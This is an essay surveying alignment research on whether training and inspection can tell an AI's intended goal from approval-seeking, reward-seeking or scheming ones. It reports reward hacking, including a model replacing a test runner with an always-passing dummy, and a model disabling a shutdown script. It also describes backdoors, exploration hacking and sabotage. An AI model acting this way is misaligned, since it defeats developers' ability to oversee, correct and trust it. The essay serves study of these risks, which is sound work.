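Numbers like 561 are called Carmichael numbers. A composite number n passes for every base exactly when no prime divides it twice and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. Below one million there are only 43 Carmichael numbers, compared with 78,498 primes, so someone who tested numbers at random could easily conclude that every passing number is prime. But if that person then has a computer search for a passing number with some further property, and few primes but many composite numbers have that property, the search may return a Carmichael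 number. In the extreme case, a search for a passing number above 17 that is divisible by 17 can return only Carmichael numbers.

The approval example has the same structure:

| Fermat test | Assistant |
|---|---|
| A number passes | The assistant predicts that people will approve of an answer |
| It passes because it is prime | People approve because the answer gives them what they want |
| It passes because of a coincidence among its factors | People approve because the answer misleads them or the assistant has tampered with the ratings |
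| A search adds a property that few primes have | Developers set a task on which few honest answers would win approval |

Suppose auditors read the assistant's network completely and find that it chooses whichever answer scores highest on some internal measure. In training, the measure was high for answers that users both wanted and approved of. The auditors want to know whether it measures what users want or what they approve of. But the measure may not distinguish the two, just as the Fermat test does not distinguish a prime from a Carmichael number. The network would then contain no representation of the difference for auditors to find, though the system could still do a great deal of harm. ARC says that in this situation the system, in a sense, doesn't know whether it is tampering with its sensors and couldn't answer honestly even if it wanted to.

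For prime numbers, a better test does exist. If n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1 are 1 and n − 1. With base 2, both 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, as they might for a prime. But 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, and 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, which also leaves 1. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 can't be prime. The Rabin–Miller test uses this idea to detect Carmichael numbers quickly.

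ARC finds the better test mildly encouraging, because it shows that the two mechanisms can be told apart efficiently even in this example, and ARC knew of no pair that couldn't be. But ARC also notes that people knew the Fermat test long before anyone found the stronger ones in the 1970s, and that there is no obvious automatic way to get from one to the other. Training might likewise produce a network that predicts approval without giving researchers a way to find the test that separates deserved approval from undeserved.

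ARC put the chance at about 20% that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The figure is low partly because the claim would have to hold for every possible computation, including those that mathematicians study, and partly because nobody has precisely defined "distinct mechanisms", which makes a counterexample hard to recognize. ARC grants that a strange counterexample might interest only theorists. It looks for methods that work in the worst case, and its argument is not evidence that trained networks usually resemble the Fermat test.

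If some mechanisms can't be told apart, ARC suggests that making the sensors harder to fool might help. It may be impossible to build sensors that a powerful system can't tamper with, but it should be easier to build ones that it can't tamper with by accident. Researchers might then be able to detect deliberate attempts. For the assistant, this would mean checking its answers carefully enough that misleading ones hardly ever win approval by luck. An assistant that regularly got misleading answers approved would have to be working out how to do so, and that work might be visible in its activations.

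### Behaviors that someone has hidden

Cryptography suggests a stricter limit on what inspection can show. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* discusses proofs that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide a behavior in a model so well that no feasible inspection will detect it, even with full access to the weights. If someone disproved those assumptions, the proofs would no longer apply, but auditors still wouldn't have a working detector.

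A backdoor makes a model behave differently on inputs that contain a secret trigger. A schemer resembles such a model because it behaves well until it sees signs that it is no longer in training, but nobody puts the bad behavior there on purpose. ARC is deliberately pessimistic in treating the training process itself as the attacker. It thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as the constructions in the proofs. ARC finds it more plausible that training leaves things hidden in a looser way, since most trained networks are already very hard for people to understand.

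Catching a hidden behavior when it starts may be easier than finding it beforehand. In ARC's simplified version of the problem, a defender must decide whether a particular input is the trigger. The defender can train several new models on the suspect model's answers to ordinary inputs. Since those inputs are unlikely to include the trigger, the new models learn only the normal behavior, and the defender can flag any input on which the suspect model disagrees with their majority vote. ARC proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can succeed if the hidden behavior is rare enough that it is unlikely to appear among the examples needed to learn such a model.

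ARC doubts that this defense would work against a schemer. The proof assumes that the trigger is chosen at random, whereas a schemer would decide when to act by reasoning about its situation. If training produced a bad goal the first time, training new models might well produce it again. A defender with less computing power may lose even in the simplified version, because the cryptographic limit also applies to attempts to catch a behavior as it starts.

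ARC's main reason for hope is that developers can observe all of training, not only the finished model. In the proofs, the attacker has a secret key, and a defender who obtained it could easily recognize the altered model. A record of training might similarly help a defender recognize a learned goal. But a key is useful because it is short and its owner knows how to use it. A training record contains an enormous number of small changes to the weights, and nobody yet knows how to find a goal in them. The record would be more useful if researchers knew what kinds of goals a given training method tends to produce, because they would then have some idea what to look for.

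### Who would act on internal evidence?

Even if auditors correctly detect a bad objective, they may not be able to persuade anyone else, argues Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*. Suppose a white-box method indicates that an action would have very bad consequences and is unlikely to be an innocent mistake, but no human can see what is wrong with the action, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doesn't think this would lead a company to withdraw the model or take some other expensive step, even if strong theory and experiments supported the method. The people deciding would want evidence based at least partly on behavior they can understand.

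Greenblatt allows for several exceptions. Auditors could use a white-box method to find an input on which the model does something obviously terrible, and then show people that behavior. They would have to disclose how hard they had searched, since almost any model may look bad on some input if researchers search hard enough. Internal evidence could also help explain past misbehavior, for example by indicating whether a model that sabotaged a research project did so deliberately. What researchers read in a model's internals might also be enough if it predicted the model's behavior well.

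Other uses don't require convincing many people. Employees who trust the evidence could monitor the model more closely. Researchers could use a good detector to test ways of preventing misalignment. A company could also commit, perhaps by contract, to do something costly if a particular detector gives a particular result.

One reader of the essay took it as a challenge to interpretability researchers to explain their results better, so that decision-makers would understand what a suspicious reading from a deception probe means. Another responded to Greenblatt's suggestion that researchers could even train against a sufficiently robust detector, worrying that this would teach models to hide their misalignment from the detector instead of removing it.

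The argument is strongest for a goal that no feasible environment would reveal, because auditors then have no bad behavior to show anyone. Better explanations would help somewhat, but an advance commitment looks more promising. People would agree on what counts as evidence before they knew which model it would affect, though they would still have to trust the detector.

### What the laboratories now aim for

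Two of the leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to understand models completely. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced their team's change in December 2025, writing that near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach and that progress toward it, including their own, had disappointed them. They now recommend choosing a task with a measurable result that matters for safety and trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning.

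The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. It spent much of 2024 on them. For the first half of that year, it mostly tried to improve how well they reconstructed activations, which taught it little about whether they were useful. When it turned to practical tasks, it found that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simple probes were better at detecting a concept that researchers already had in mind.

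Nanda would now rather explain misbehavior that someone has already caught. The DeepMind team did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a shutdown script after being told that it would be shut down before it finished a series of math problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and it always complied when the researchers stated that shutdown came first. They didn't need a white-box method to find this. The result is good evidence that the model wasn't trying to preserve itself in that case, but it concerns one behavior that researchers could reproduce and vary.

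One critic commented on the post that scientists can rarely predict the uses of their most important discoveries, so researchers who insist on a practical goal may never make such discoveries. Nanda and colleagues concede this might be true. They want part of the field to continue basic research, but think too many researchers already prefer it.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team used to concentrate on a full account of the mechanisms inside neural networks. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main applications are detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behavior, such as the recent cybersecurity incidents. Both look for signs that something is wrong. Anthropic already runs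 monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. They would have to be even more reliable for a clean result to show that a model has no bad objective.

Even so, the team expects to need them more, because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

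## What does training favor when two goals earn the same reward?

A record of training could help auditors identify a goal, as ARC hopes, if different goals left different traces in it. In reinforcement learning, those traces depend mainly on rewards, and rewards depend on behavior. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. For an action a that the model took in situation s, the weights then change in proportion to

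advantage × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the model gave the action, and the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. No term in the formula represents a goal. When the assistant trained on human ratings writes a good summary, training strengthens whichever motive produced it, whether helping the user or winning approval.

### Placing goals on a causal graph

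Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from this fact and ask which goals training can separate. They treat a model as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that affect its behavior. Training selects a pattern if the behavior it causes increases the pattern's influence over later behavior. They define a motivation dispositionally, as a pattern that favors whatever actions it predicts will lead to some result X.

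Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases it passes plus a score from a reward model. Simplified, the causal graph is a chain:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power → whatever that power can achieve

"Influence in deployment" means only that the pattern still affects the model's behavior once people are using it. You can estimate how well a motive fits by finding its aim on the graph and asking whether an agent that competently pursued that aim would also increase the motive's influence.

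Suppose a task has ten tests worth one point each, one of the tests is wrong, and a reward model gives up to 5 more points for the agent's report. An agent with the intended motive writes correct code, passes nine tests and admits that one fails. The reward model takes off a point for the admission, so the agent earns 9 + 4 = 13. An agent could earn 10 + 5 = 15 by adding a special case for the wrong test and writing a more confident report. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three families of motive that would lead an agent to do this.

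| Motive | Aim | Reward | Likely behavior in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Correct code and an honest report | 13 | What the developers wanted |
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence in deployment | 15 | Whatever training would reward |
| Schemer | Something that long-term power would help achieve | 15 | Good behavior until it can safely gain power |
| Mixture of narrower motives | Passing every test, pleasing the reward model | 15 | Depends on the motives, often much as in training |

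A fitness-seeker aims to be selected, or aims for something close to that, such as reward. A schemer wants something that being selected would help it achieve, such as making as many paperclips as possible in the long run, so it seeks reward as a means to power. Mallen and Shlegeris call a mixture of narrower motives a kludge. These motives concern earlier steps toward being selected, and some may be active only in certain contexts. For example, Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model at Anthropic that was motivated to cheat in coding tasks but behaved well in chat.

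Each family has some disadvantage. A mixture may have no suitable motive for a new kind of task, so training on varied tasks tends to strengthen more general motives. But if developers use only a few reward functions, one narrow motive for each may be enough. A schemer may give up some reward to pursue its real aim in another way, or mistake a test for a real opportunity and get caught. Whether training favors a motive can also depend on what the agent can do. An agent that wants a high reward number in the log files will work hard at its tasks as long as that is the only way to raise the number. If it can edit the logs without changing the reward that training uses, its motive no longer helps it get selected.

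The intended motive earns less reward than the others whenever the reward is flawed, but the difference may be small. If one task in 50 has a wrong test like the one above, the honest agent earns on average only 0.04 points less per task. Current models probably finish training without trying some of the cheats that would earn more reward, and training can't strengthen behavior that never occurs. A weak unintended motive might also control behavior only in the few tasks where honesty lowers the reward, while the intended motive controls it elsewhere. Developers can reduce the difference by correcting the reward or by changing the instructions to permit the rewarded behavior.

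### Tests that offer a real reward

Even within one family, different goals can earn the same reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes an agent that wants a high reward for the whole task from one that cares only about the return on its current action:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Language models often get a single reward R at the end of a task. Without discounting (γ = 1), the return on every action is then R, and the two agents behave identically. The difference could still matter for safety. An agent that cares about a whole long task might find that seizing control is the best way to secure its reward. But an agent can hardly seize control in a single action, so one that chooses each action only for that action's return would need its separate actions to work together.

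A developer could try to expose a reward-seeker with what Redwood Research calls an honest test. The developer gives the model real control over its own weights and training process inside an isolated environment, and watches whether it gives itself the maximum reward. This partly recreates the situation where an approval-seeking assistant could take control of its own ratings. A reward-seeker should take the reward even if it knows that the developers will then not release it. An influence-seeker should refuse because it wants to remain active in deployment, and a schemer should refuse because it needs to be deployed.

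The test works only if the model trusts the offer. If developers train against the results, the model may learn not to believe such offers. Repeatedly rejecting models that fail also favors influence-seekers and schemers, which can deliberately pass. Passing can therefore be evidence against plain reward-seeking, but it does little to rule out motives that are harder to notice.

### Limits of the model and objections to it

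The graph leaves out the order in which an AI system learns things. A system that was punished early for a clumsy cheat may never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think such path dependence is somewhat plausible, and that their model would predict little if path dependence were strong. They also expect the model to be less useful if AI systems eventually do most of the work of building their successors, because those systems might shape their successors' motives far more deliberately than current training does.

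One reader who recommended the post objected that it omits reflection, which may be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AI systems. Redwood Research considered reflection in later work. A fitness-seeker that thinks about its goals may find that "reward" has no clear meaning in many situations outside training. If it also has a weak long-term goal, that goal may become dominant, because a long-term goal gives the agent a reason to preserve it, while a desire for immediate reward does not. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how such a change could spread if one copy of a model adopts an ambitious goal during deployment, perhaps because someone gave it a very ambitious task, and passes the goal to other copies through shared memory. An account of a model's motives that was correct at release might then be out of date a few months later.

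Readers also questioned whether the three families are the right distinction, since a model from any family could behave well or badly after release. One suggested asking instead whether a model acts consistently in training and deployment. Mallen replied that schemers are much more dangerous, because a fitness-seeker would more likely than not keep behaving roughly as it did in training. The same reader pointed out that companies now shape motives partly by training models on written principles and on documents about themselves, and said this seems quite different from selecting for reward. Mallen answered that the graph can include any selection process but may become complicated.

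Mallen and Shlegeris note that their definition of a motive is flexible enough to describe any behavior as a large enough collection of narrow motives. No experiment could therefore refute the general framework. It helps identify goals that would have lost reward, but choosing among the goals that wouldn't have lost any requires a prior over them.

### Can training reach what observers cannot?

An observer sees only a model's answer, but the gradient depends on the computation that produced it. Redwood Research's *There are two fundamentally different constraints on schemers* argues that training can therefore sometimes weaken a motive that nobody has noticed. Suppose a schemer deliberately gives poor answers when it helps with safety research. To detect this from its behavior, people would have to know how well an equally capable honest model would do. Training doesn't need that comparison.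 If the model knows both the answer it wants to give and the one people want, and training directly makes the second more likely, the update should push against the scheming even if everyone thinks the poor answers were honest mistakes.

A toy model shows when this works. Let h be the strength of whatever makes the model give the wanted answer, and s the strength of a motive to give a bad one. Let c be 1 when the model has something to gain from a bad answer and 0 when it doesn't. Suppose the probability of the wanted answer is

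p = 1 / (1 + e^−(h − cs))

If the wanted answer earns 1 point and a bad one earns 0, the expected reward is p. Training changes each strength in proportion to its effect on p:

∂p/∂h = p(1 − p)

∂p/∂s = −c × p(1 − p)

| Schemer's behavior | h | s | c | p | Pressure on s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotages half the time | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Has nothing to gain from sabotage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
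| Sabotages almost every time | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0.0009 | −0.0009 |

Training puts strong pressure on the motive of a schemer that sabotages half its answers. It puts none on the motive of a schemer that behaves well because it has nothing to gain, even though s is just as large. And if the model almost never gives the wanted answer, training has hardly any good answers to reinforce. A schemer could bring this about on purpose by avoiding the behavior that training would strengthen, which researchers call exploration hacking. (Training on answers written by someone else would get around the problem, if developers had such answers.)

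Even the strong pressure acts only partly on the motive, because training raises h as fast as it lowers s. By the time the half-hearted saboteur gives the wanted answer 95% of the time, h has risen to 4.5 and s has fallen only to 1.5, which is half the original motive to sabotage. A real network has many more ways to improve its score. For example, Mallen and Shlegeris mention that an honest coding agent that loses reward on an incorrect test might keep its motive and instead come to believe that the developers wanted it to special-case the test.

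Redwood Research also warns that training may need many examples. If developers catch a model trying to escape once, that example probably won't help much in training the tendency away, but it is very strong evidence for people deciding whether to trust the model.

The argument gives convincing reason to expect that training can affect hidden motives, but only when a motive changes behavior in a way that training can reward or punish. It doesn't cover two goals that earn the same reward throughout training. Even when training does weaken a motive, developers see only the reward go up, which would also happen if the model had merely learned to give better answers. To learn what happened to the motive, they would still need to test or inspect the model.

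### The same cheating, different consequences

Researchers have tested how much a rewarded behavior determines what else a model learns. They usually study reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend. The best-known study is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), which trained models in coding environments that Anthropic used for its own products. The researchers told the models about possible cheats, such as ending the program before any test ran, either in the prompt or through invented documents. Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, such as by sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious users. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misbehavior emergent misalignment.

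MacDiarmid and colleagues then added a line to the training prompt that presented cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models still learned to cheat, but without the wider misbehavior.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and described two ways to cheat. They did five training runs for each version of the prompt, then averaged ten measures of misalignment. Eight came from an automated auditor that used 101 scenarios. The other two tested whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system or falsely accuse a human colleague of breaking the law. Models that had learned to cheat without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The inoculated models scored about the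 same as models that had never learned to cheat.

The behavioral selection model offers an explanation. When the instructions forbid cheating or imply that it is wrong, an agent that follows them earns less reward than one that doesn't. When they permit cheating, an agent that follows them earns just as much. But the inoculated model didn't behave exactly like the other one, because cheating with permission is a different act from cheating without it. The experiment shows that how the task was described is also important, and a list of actions and rewards leaves it out.

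Other attempts to reproduce the result have been less consistent. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models and reliably produced reward hacking, but did not reliably produce the wider misbehavior. They also compared six versions of the prompt on a small model. The highest rates of misbehavior in the blackmail and false-accusation tests came with inoculation prompts, the opposite of what Anthropic found. This is weak evidence because each prompt was run only once and chance can make a large difference. Two runs of the small model with the same data and rewards but different random seeds both learned to cheat, yet one framed its colleague in 65% of trials and the other in 39%.

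In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov let two larger open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, discover cheats for themselves in a varied set of coding environments, and found essentially no misbehavior beyond the cheating. GPT-OSS often wrote that it would cheat before doing so, and once replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Telling the models during training that cheating was completely unacceptable lowered their reward for a while, but they soon resumed cheating and still showed no broader change.

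The details suggest that these models had learned a mixture of narrower motives. A general reward-seeker should look for ways to raise its score in any task that has one. In one maze task outside the training set, the models could have searched the file system for the reward function and exploited it. They did exploit it the few times they found it, but they seldom looked. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that training taught the models a set of cheats and a mild preference for using them. They can't rule out that longer or better-tuned training would have produced a more general drive.

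It is unclear why their results differ from Anthropic's. Both models can become broadly misaligned, as they did when Yudelson and Ivanov had them imitate insecure code. The invented documents may have taught Anthropic's models to see reward hacking as part of a bad character. But Jose and Stastny got wider misbehavior without such documents, although their prompts described the cheats.

### Predicting what a model will learn from its training

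Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find weaknesses. The model then spoke favorably of cheating, even when challenged, and approved more of its own cheating. But after four runs in which it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every run without the documents. Anyone who knew about the documents and had interviewed the model before those runs would have expected the inoculation to work.

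Documents did have the intended effect when they linked reward hacking to something new. A model trained on documents saying that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny think this training can create a new association more easily than it can break an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that models learn from ordinary text. They tested one model in one environment, and a larger set of documents might work better.

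A good result after inoculation can also mislead. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) reexamined models trained to write insecure code for users who said they needed it for teaching. Earlier tests had found no broad misalignment in these models, unlike in models trained to give the same code to users who hadn't asked for it. When Dubiński and colleagues reworded the test questions to resemble the teaching requests, GPT-4.1's rate of misaligned answers rose from near zero to 7.1%, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero under both wordings. GPT-4o showed almost no effect, with a rate of 0.3%.

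Inoculation prompts can act as triggers in the same way. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that told it to. When Dubiński and colleagues then used that prompt with unrelated questions, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned if the model had trained on another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had trained on its own. The effect may be weaker in reinforcement learning, since training on a model's own answers is closer to it, but these experiments used imitation instead of reward.

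Here a training record helps testers choose which wording to try. Someone who knew only that the model had passed the standard questions would have had no particular reason to mention a class. A record can also contain unplanned decorrelation tests. Suppose raters sometimes approved of answers that users didn't really want, and the assistant kept giving the wanted answer in thousands of such cases despite lower ratings. That would be good evidence against approval as its goal, provided the assistant could tell what the raters would prefer. If it learned to give the approved answer instead, the record would be evidence against the intended goal, at least in situations of that kind.

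No training episode will have given the assistant a real chance to take permanent control of its ratings. An assistant that would take that chance and one that wouldn't could therefore have earned the same reward in every episode. Any reason to expect one rather than the other has to come from the training method's inductive bias.

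## Can inductive bias decide between goals that fit training equally well?

Suppose that helping users and winning approval would have earned the assistant the same reward in every training episode. The Bayes factor between the two goals is then 1, so judging between them depends on their odds before training, called the prior. Developers could estimate the prior by repeating the same training a thousand times from different random starting points, if they could see which goal each model ended up with. Because they have no way of seeing the goal, researchers instead argue about the prior from theory, or measure it in cases where a test can separate the goals.

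### Simplicity depends on the language

Many of the theoretical arguments start from the idea that training prefers simple solutions. One common rule halves a goal's prior probability for every extra bit in its shortest description:

P(goal) ∝ 2^(−length in bits)

If "get approved" takes 10 fewer bits to describe than "do what users want", this rule favors it by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1. If these are the only two candidates, the probability that the system's goal is "get approved" is 99.9%, even though 10 bits is only slightly more than a computer uses to store one letter.

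The length of a description depends on the language. Suppose one language has a short word for approval and has to build "what users want" out of other terms, while another language does the reverse:

| | Language 1 | Language 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Get approved" | 5 bits | 20 bits |
| "Do what users want" | 15 bits | 5 bits |
| Odds | 1,024 to 1 for approval | 32,768 to 1 for what users want |

A standard theorem limits this effect. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest descriptions of a thing differ in length by at most a constant, which is the length of a program that translates one language into the other. When people use simplicity to predict data, enough evidence usually outweighs this constant. Here no further evidence separates the goals, so a constant of a few dozen bits is enough to reverse which goal counts as simpler, and a translator can easily be much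 longer than that.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, make the related objection that a short description makes a goal likely only if likely goals have short descriptions in the language used, in which case "simple" just means "likely". To judge which goals are likely, researchers have to find out which ones are easy for a particular network to learn, given its structure and what it has already learned.

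### Counting goals

Another approach is to count the possible goals of each kind. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys to draw from, and no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith applied this to schemers in a 2023 report. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because good behavior in training will help it gain the power to pursue that goal later. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore earn high reward, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith is more convinced by a looser version, that the possibility of a schemer deserves substantial weight because there seem to be "lots of ways" to end up with one.

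Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems, with 19,999 possible answers to each. A function that fits the 992 examples can give any answers to the rest, so one picked at random would get about 5,000 of the remaining 99,999,008 right. Very few of the functions that fit the examples add correctly, yet networks do learn to add.

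Networks can represent bad functions, meaning ones that fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fail in this way. These networks got nearly everything right on the training data but less than 53% right on new data, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on new data, even though many bad solutions were close by.

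Belrose and Pope object to relying on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when we have no reason to prefer any of them. Under this rule, the probability that an AI is a schemer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If they are "schemer" and "not a schemer", the probability is a half. If they are the intended motive, a fitness-seeker, a schemer and a mixture, it is a quarter. If we count every long-term goal a schemer could have as a separate possibility, it is close to 1.

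### Counting programs instead

Defenders of the argument say we should count programs, or settings of a network's weights, rather than functions. In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes explains that the counting argument and the simplicity argument then become the same. If a program needs k particular bits of an N-bit string, the other N − k can be anything, so 2^(N−k) strings contain it, a fraction 2^(−k) of the total. Shorter programs therefore take up a larger share of the space.

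Counting programs does not imply that networks fail to generalize. One program might add, while another looks up each answer in a table filled in at random. Specifying one table entry takes log₂ 19,999 ≈ 14.3 bits, so getting the 992 entries in the training data right takes about 14,200 bits. The other entries can be anything, so they require no bits. A program that adds gets all 992 right automatically, so programs that add outnumber tables that fit the data as long as the code for adding is less than about 1.8 kilobytes longer than the instruction to use a table.

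A schemer's long-term goal resembles a table entry that training never checks. If the schemer is competent, it behaves well whatever the goal is, so the data don't cost it anything. We are then left comparing two lengths:

- the bits needed to specify the intended goal
- the bits needed to make the model want something in the long term and realize that good behavior will help it get there

I think one part of the counting argument, as Byrnes presents it, still holds: success at addition doesn't show that training avoids schemers.

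But it doesn't show which length is smaller. Byrnes adds that the argument has almost no force for models that can't scheme, such as the CoinRun agent.

Another commenter doubts that the number of goals that fit training matters once the goals are weighted by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is near 0.6. Similarly, when a few of the CoinRun levels had the coin in a random place, countless strange goals would still have fitted the levels, but the agents mostly learned to get the coin.

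### Which kind of model is simplest or fastest?

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) compares three kinds of model that all understand what the developers want and behave perfectly in training.

| Kind of model | Why it behaves well | What its objective has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | It has the intended goal | The whole intended goal |
| Corrigibly aligned | It wants to find out what the developers want and do that | Where to find out |
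| Deceptively aligned (a schemer) | It wants something else later | Any long-term goal |

Hubinger assumes that all three need the same world knowledge and planning ability, so they differ mainly in the length of their objectives. The intended goal gets longer as the task gets more complicated, while a schemer's goal, such as "as many gold coins as possible, forever", stays the same length. A bias toward simplicity should therefore favor the schemer on a complicated enough task.

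A schemer, however, also has to locate the developers' wishes in its knowledge of the world, or it couldn't imitate a model that cares about them. If it can do that by general reasoning, a corrigibly aligned model can presumably do the same, and the schemer has much less of an advantage. Hubinger thinks the corrigibly aligned model's task is still harder, because its objective must point to exactly the right thing. If the objective points to the wrong thing, the model won't correct it after learning more, just as a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother won't correct itself when it learns more about ducks. A schemer would correct its behavior at once, since it only wants to do whatever training rewards.

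A preference for fast computation counts against the schemer, which must first work out why it should behave well. Hubinger doesn't expect this to help much. In one translation experiment, the networks just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new data, and larger ones did better. Developers want models that generalize, so they will probably keep choosing networks with more computation than they need to fit the training data.

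Belrose and Pope mention two other biases that might work against scheming. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallow ones, which would have difficulty with long chains of if-then reasoning. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behavior completely in response to subtle signs that it is safe to act. Neither point is decisive for language models. They can spread a chain of reasoning over many written tokens, and the models that Dubiński and colleagues studied switched from good answers to bad ones when the wording of a question changed.

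These arguments also assume that a model has an objective separate from the rest of its machinery. Belrose and Pope doubt this, because a planner that could serve any goal would have to store a lot of information useless for its current one. Even an explicit objective may not describe what a system does. In their example, a hospital's system generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the system considers more plans, it will probably find one that fools the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but it won't start blackmailing the hospital's managers.

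Hubinger concludes that training will produce schemers by default, while Belrose and Pope put the probability at perhaps 0.1% or less. With estimates this far apart, theory hasn't settled the prior. Hubinger says that nobody knows how strong the bias toward schemers is. Combining several models might be enough to overcome a bias of 10 bits, but developers may have to change training fundamentally to overcome one of 10,000 bits.

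### Does the route through training matter?

A prior based on simplicity or speed is most useful if training has low path dependence, meaning that similar runs end at much the same solution. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* explains that researchers can then reason about priors and updates and ignore the details of training. With high path dependence, chance events early in training affect the final model, and researchers have to ask which solutions training is likely to reach first.

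Hubinger argues that high path dependence also favors schemers. Early in training, a model picks up rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as going right in CoinRun. To become internally aligned, it would have to refine these into the intended goal before it learned how its training works, which is unlikely because each further correction increases reward only slightly. Once the model understands its training, it can improve faster by adopting a long-term goal, such as getting coins forever, which gives it a reason to use everything it knows about what the developers want. Its behavior is then as good as its knowledge allows, so training no longer corrects the goal.

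The weak point in this account is the change to a long-term goal. Gradient descent takes small steps, and each one has to increase reward. A model that gives slightly more weight to the future, but has not yet worked out why it should behave well in training, might sacrifice some reward now for coins later. Hubinger acknowledges that the real process will be much messier.

There is evidence for both low and high path dependence in training. In grokking, a network seems to learn nothing general about an arithmetic task for a long time and then arrives at the exact method, apparently regardless of what it did before. Mingard and colleagues compared how often gradient descent finds a particular solution with how often random weights that happen to perform well give the same one, and the probabilities were fairly similar. But researchers who fine-tuned the language model BERT several times on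 the same data found that the resulting models sometimes did equally well on new kinds of examples and sometimes did completely differently. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence.

Brown and Young's maze agents allow a more exact answer, at least for small networks. They tried to predict which objects an agent would prefer from its training history alone. In their model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training on an object raises its value toward a fixed target. Features that the network detects more easily get a larger share of the increase.

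Suppose the target is 5, every value starts at 0, and a shape gets four times as large a share as a color. Training on a red cross gives "cross" 4 points and "red" 1. If the next target is a red ring, it already has 1 point for being red and needs only 4 more, of which "ring" gets 3.2 and "red" 0.8. Reversing the two stages gives a different result:

| Feature | Red cross, then red ring | Red ring, then red cross |
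|---|---|---|
| Cross | 4 | 3.2 |
| Ring | 3.2 | 4 |
| Red | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Suppose the agent is now in a maze with a black cross and a black ring, and black is worth nothing. If it chooses one of them, the probability that it chooses the cross is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) ≈ 69% after the first order of training and 31% after the second. Both agents were trained on the same two tasks and learned to do them equally well.

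The numbers in this example are invented, but Brown and Young found the same pattern in real agents. When two targets shared a feature, the agent valued the shared feature more and the new one less, and changing the order of the training stages could significantly change its preferences. Their full model uses 10 variables to represent each agent, which is a network with 4.8 million weights. After they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well overall, so order had a real but fairly small effect. They used only one type of network, and because they did only one training run per agent, they couldn't measure how much chance alone matters.

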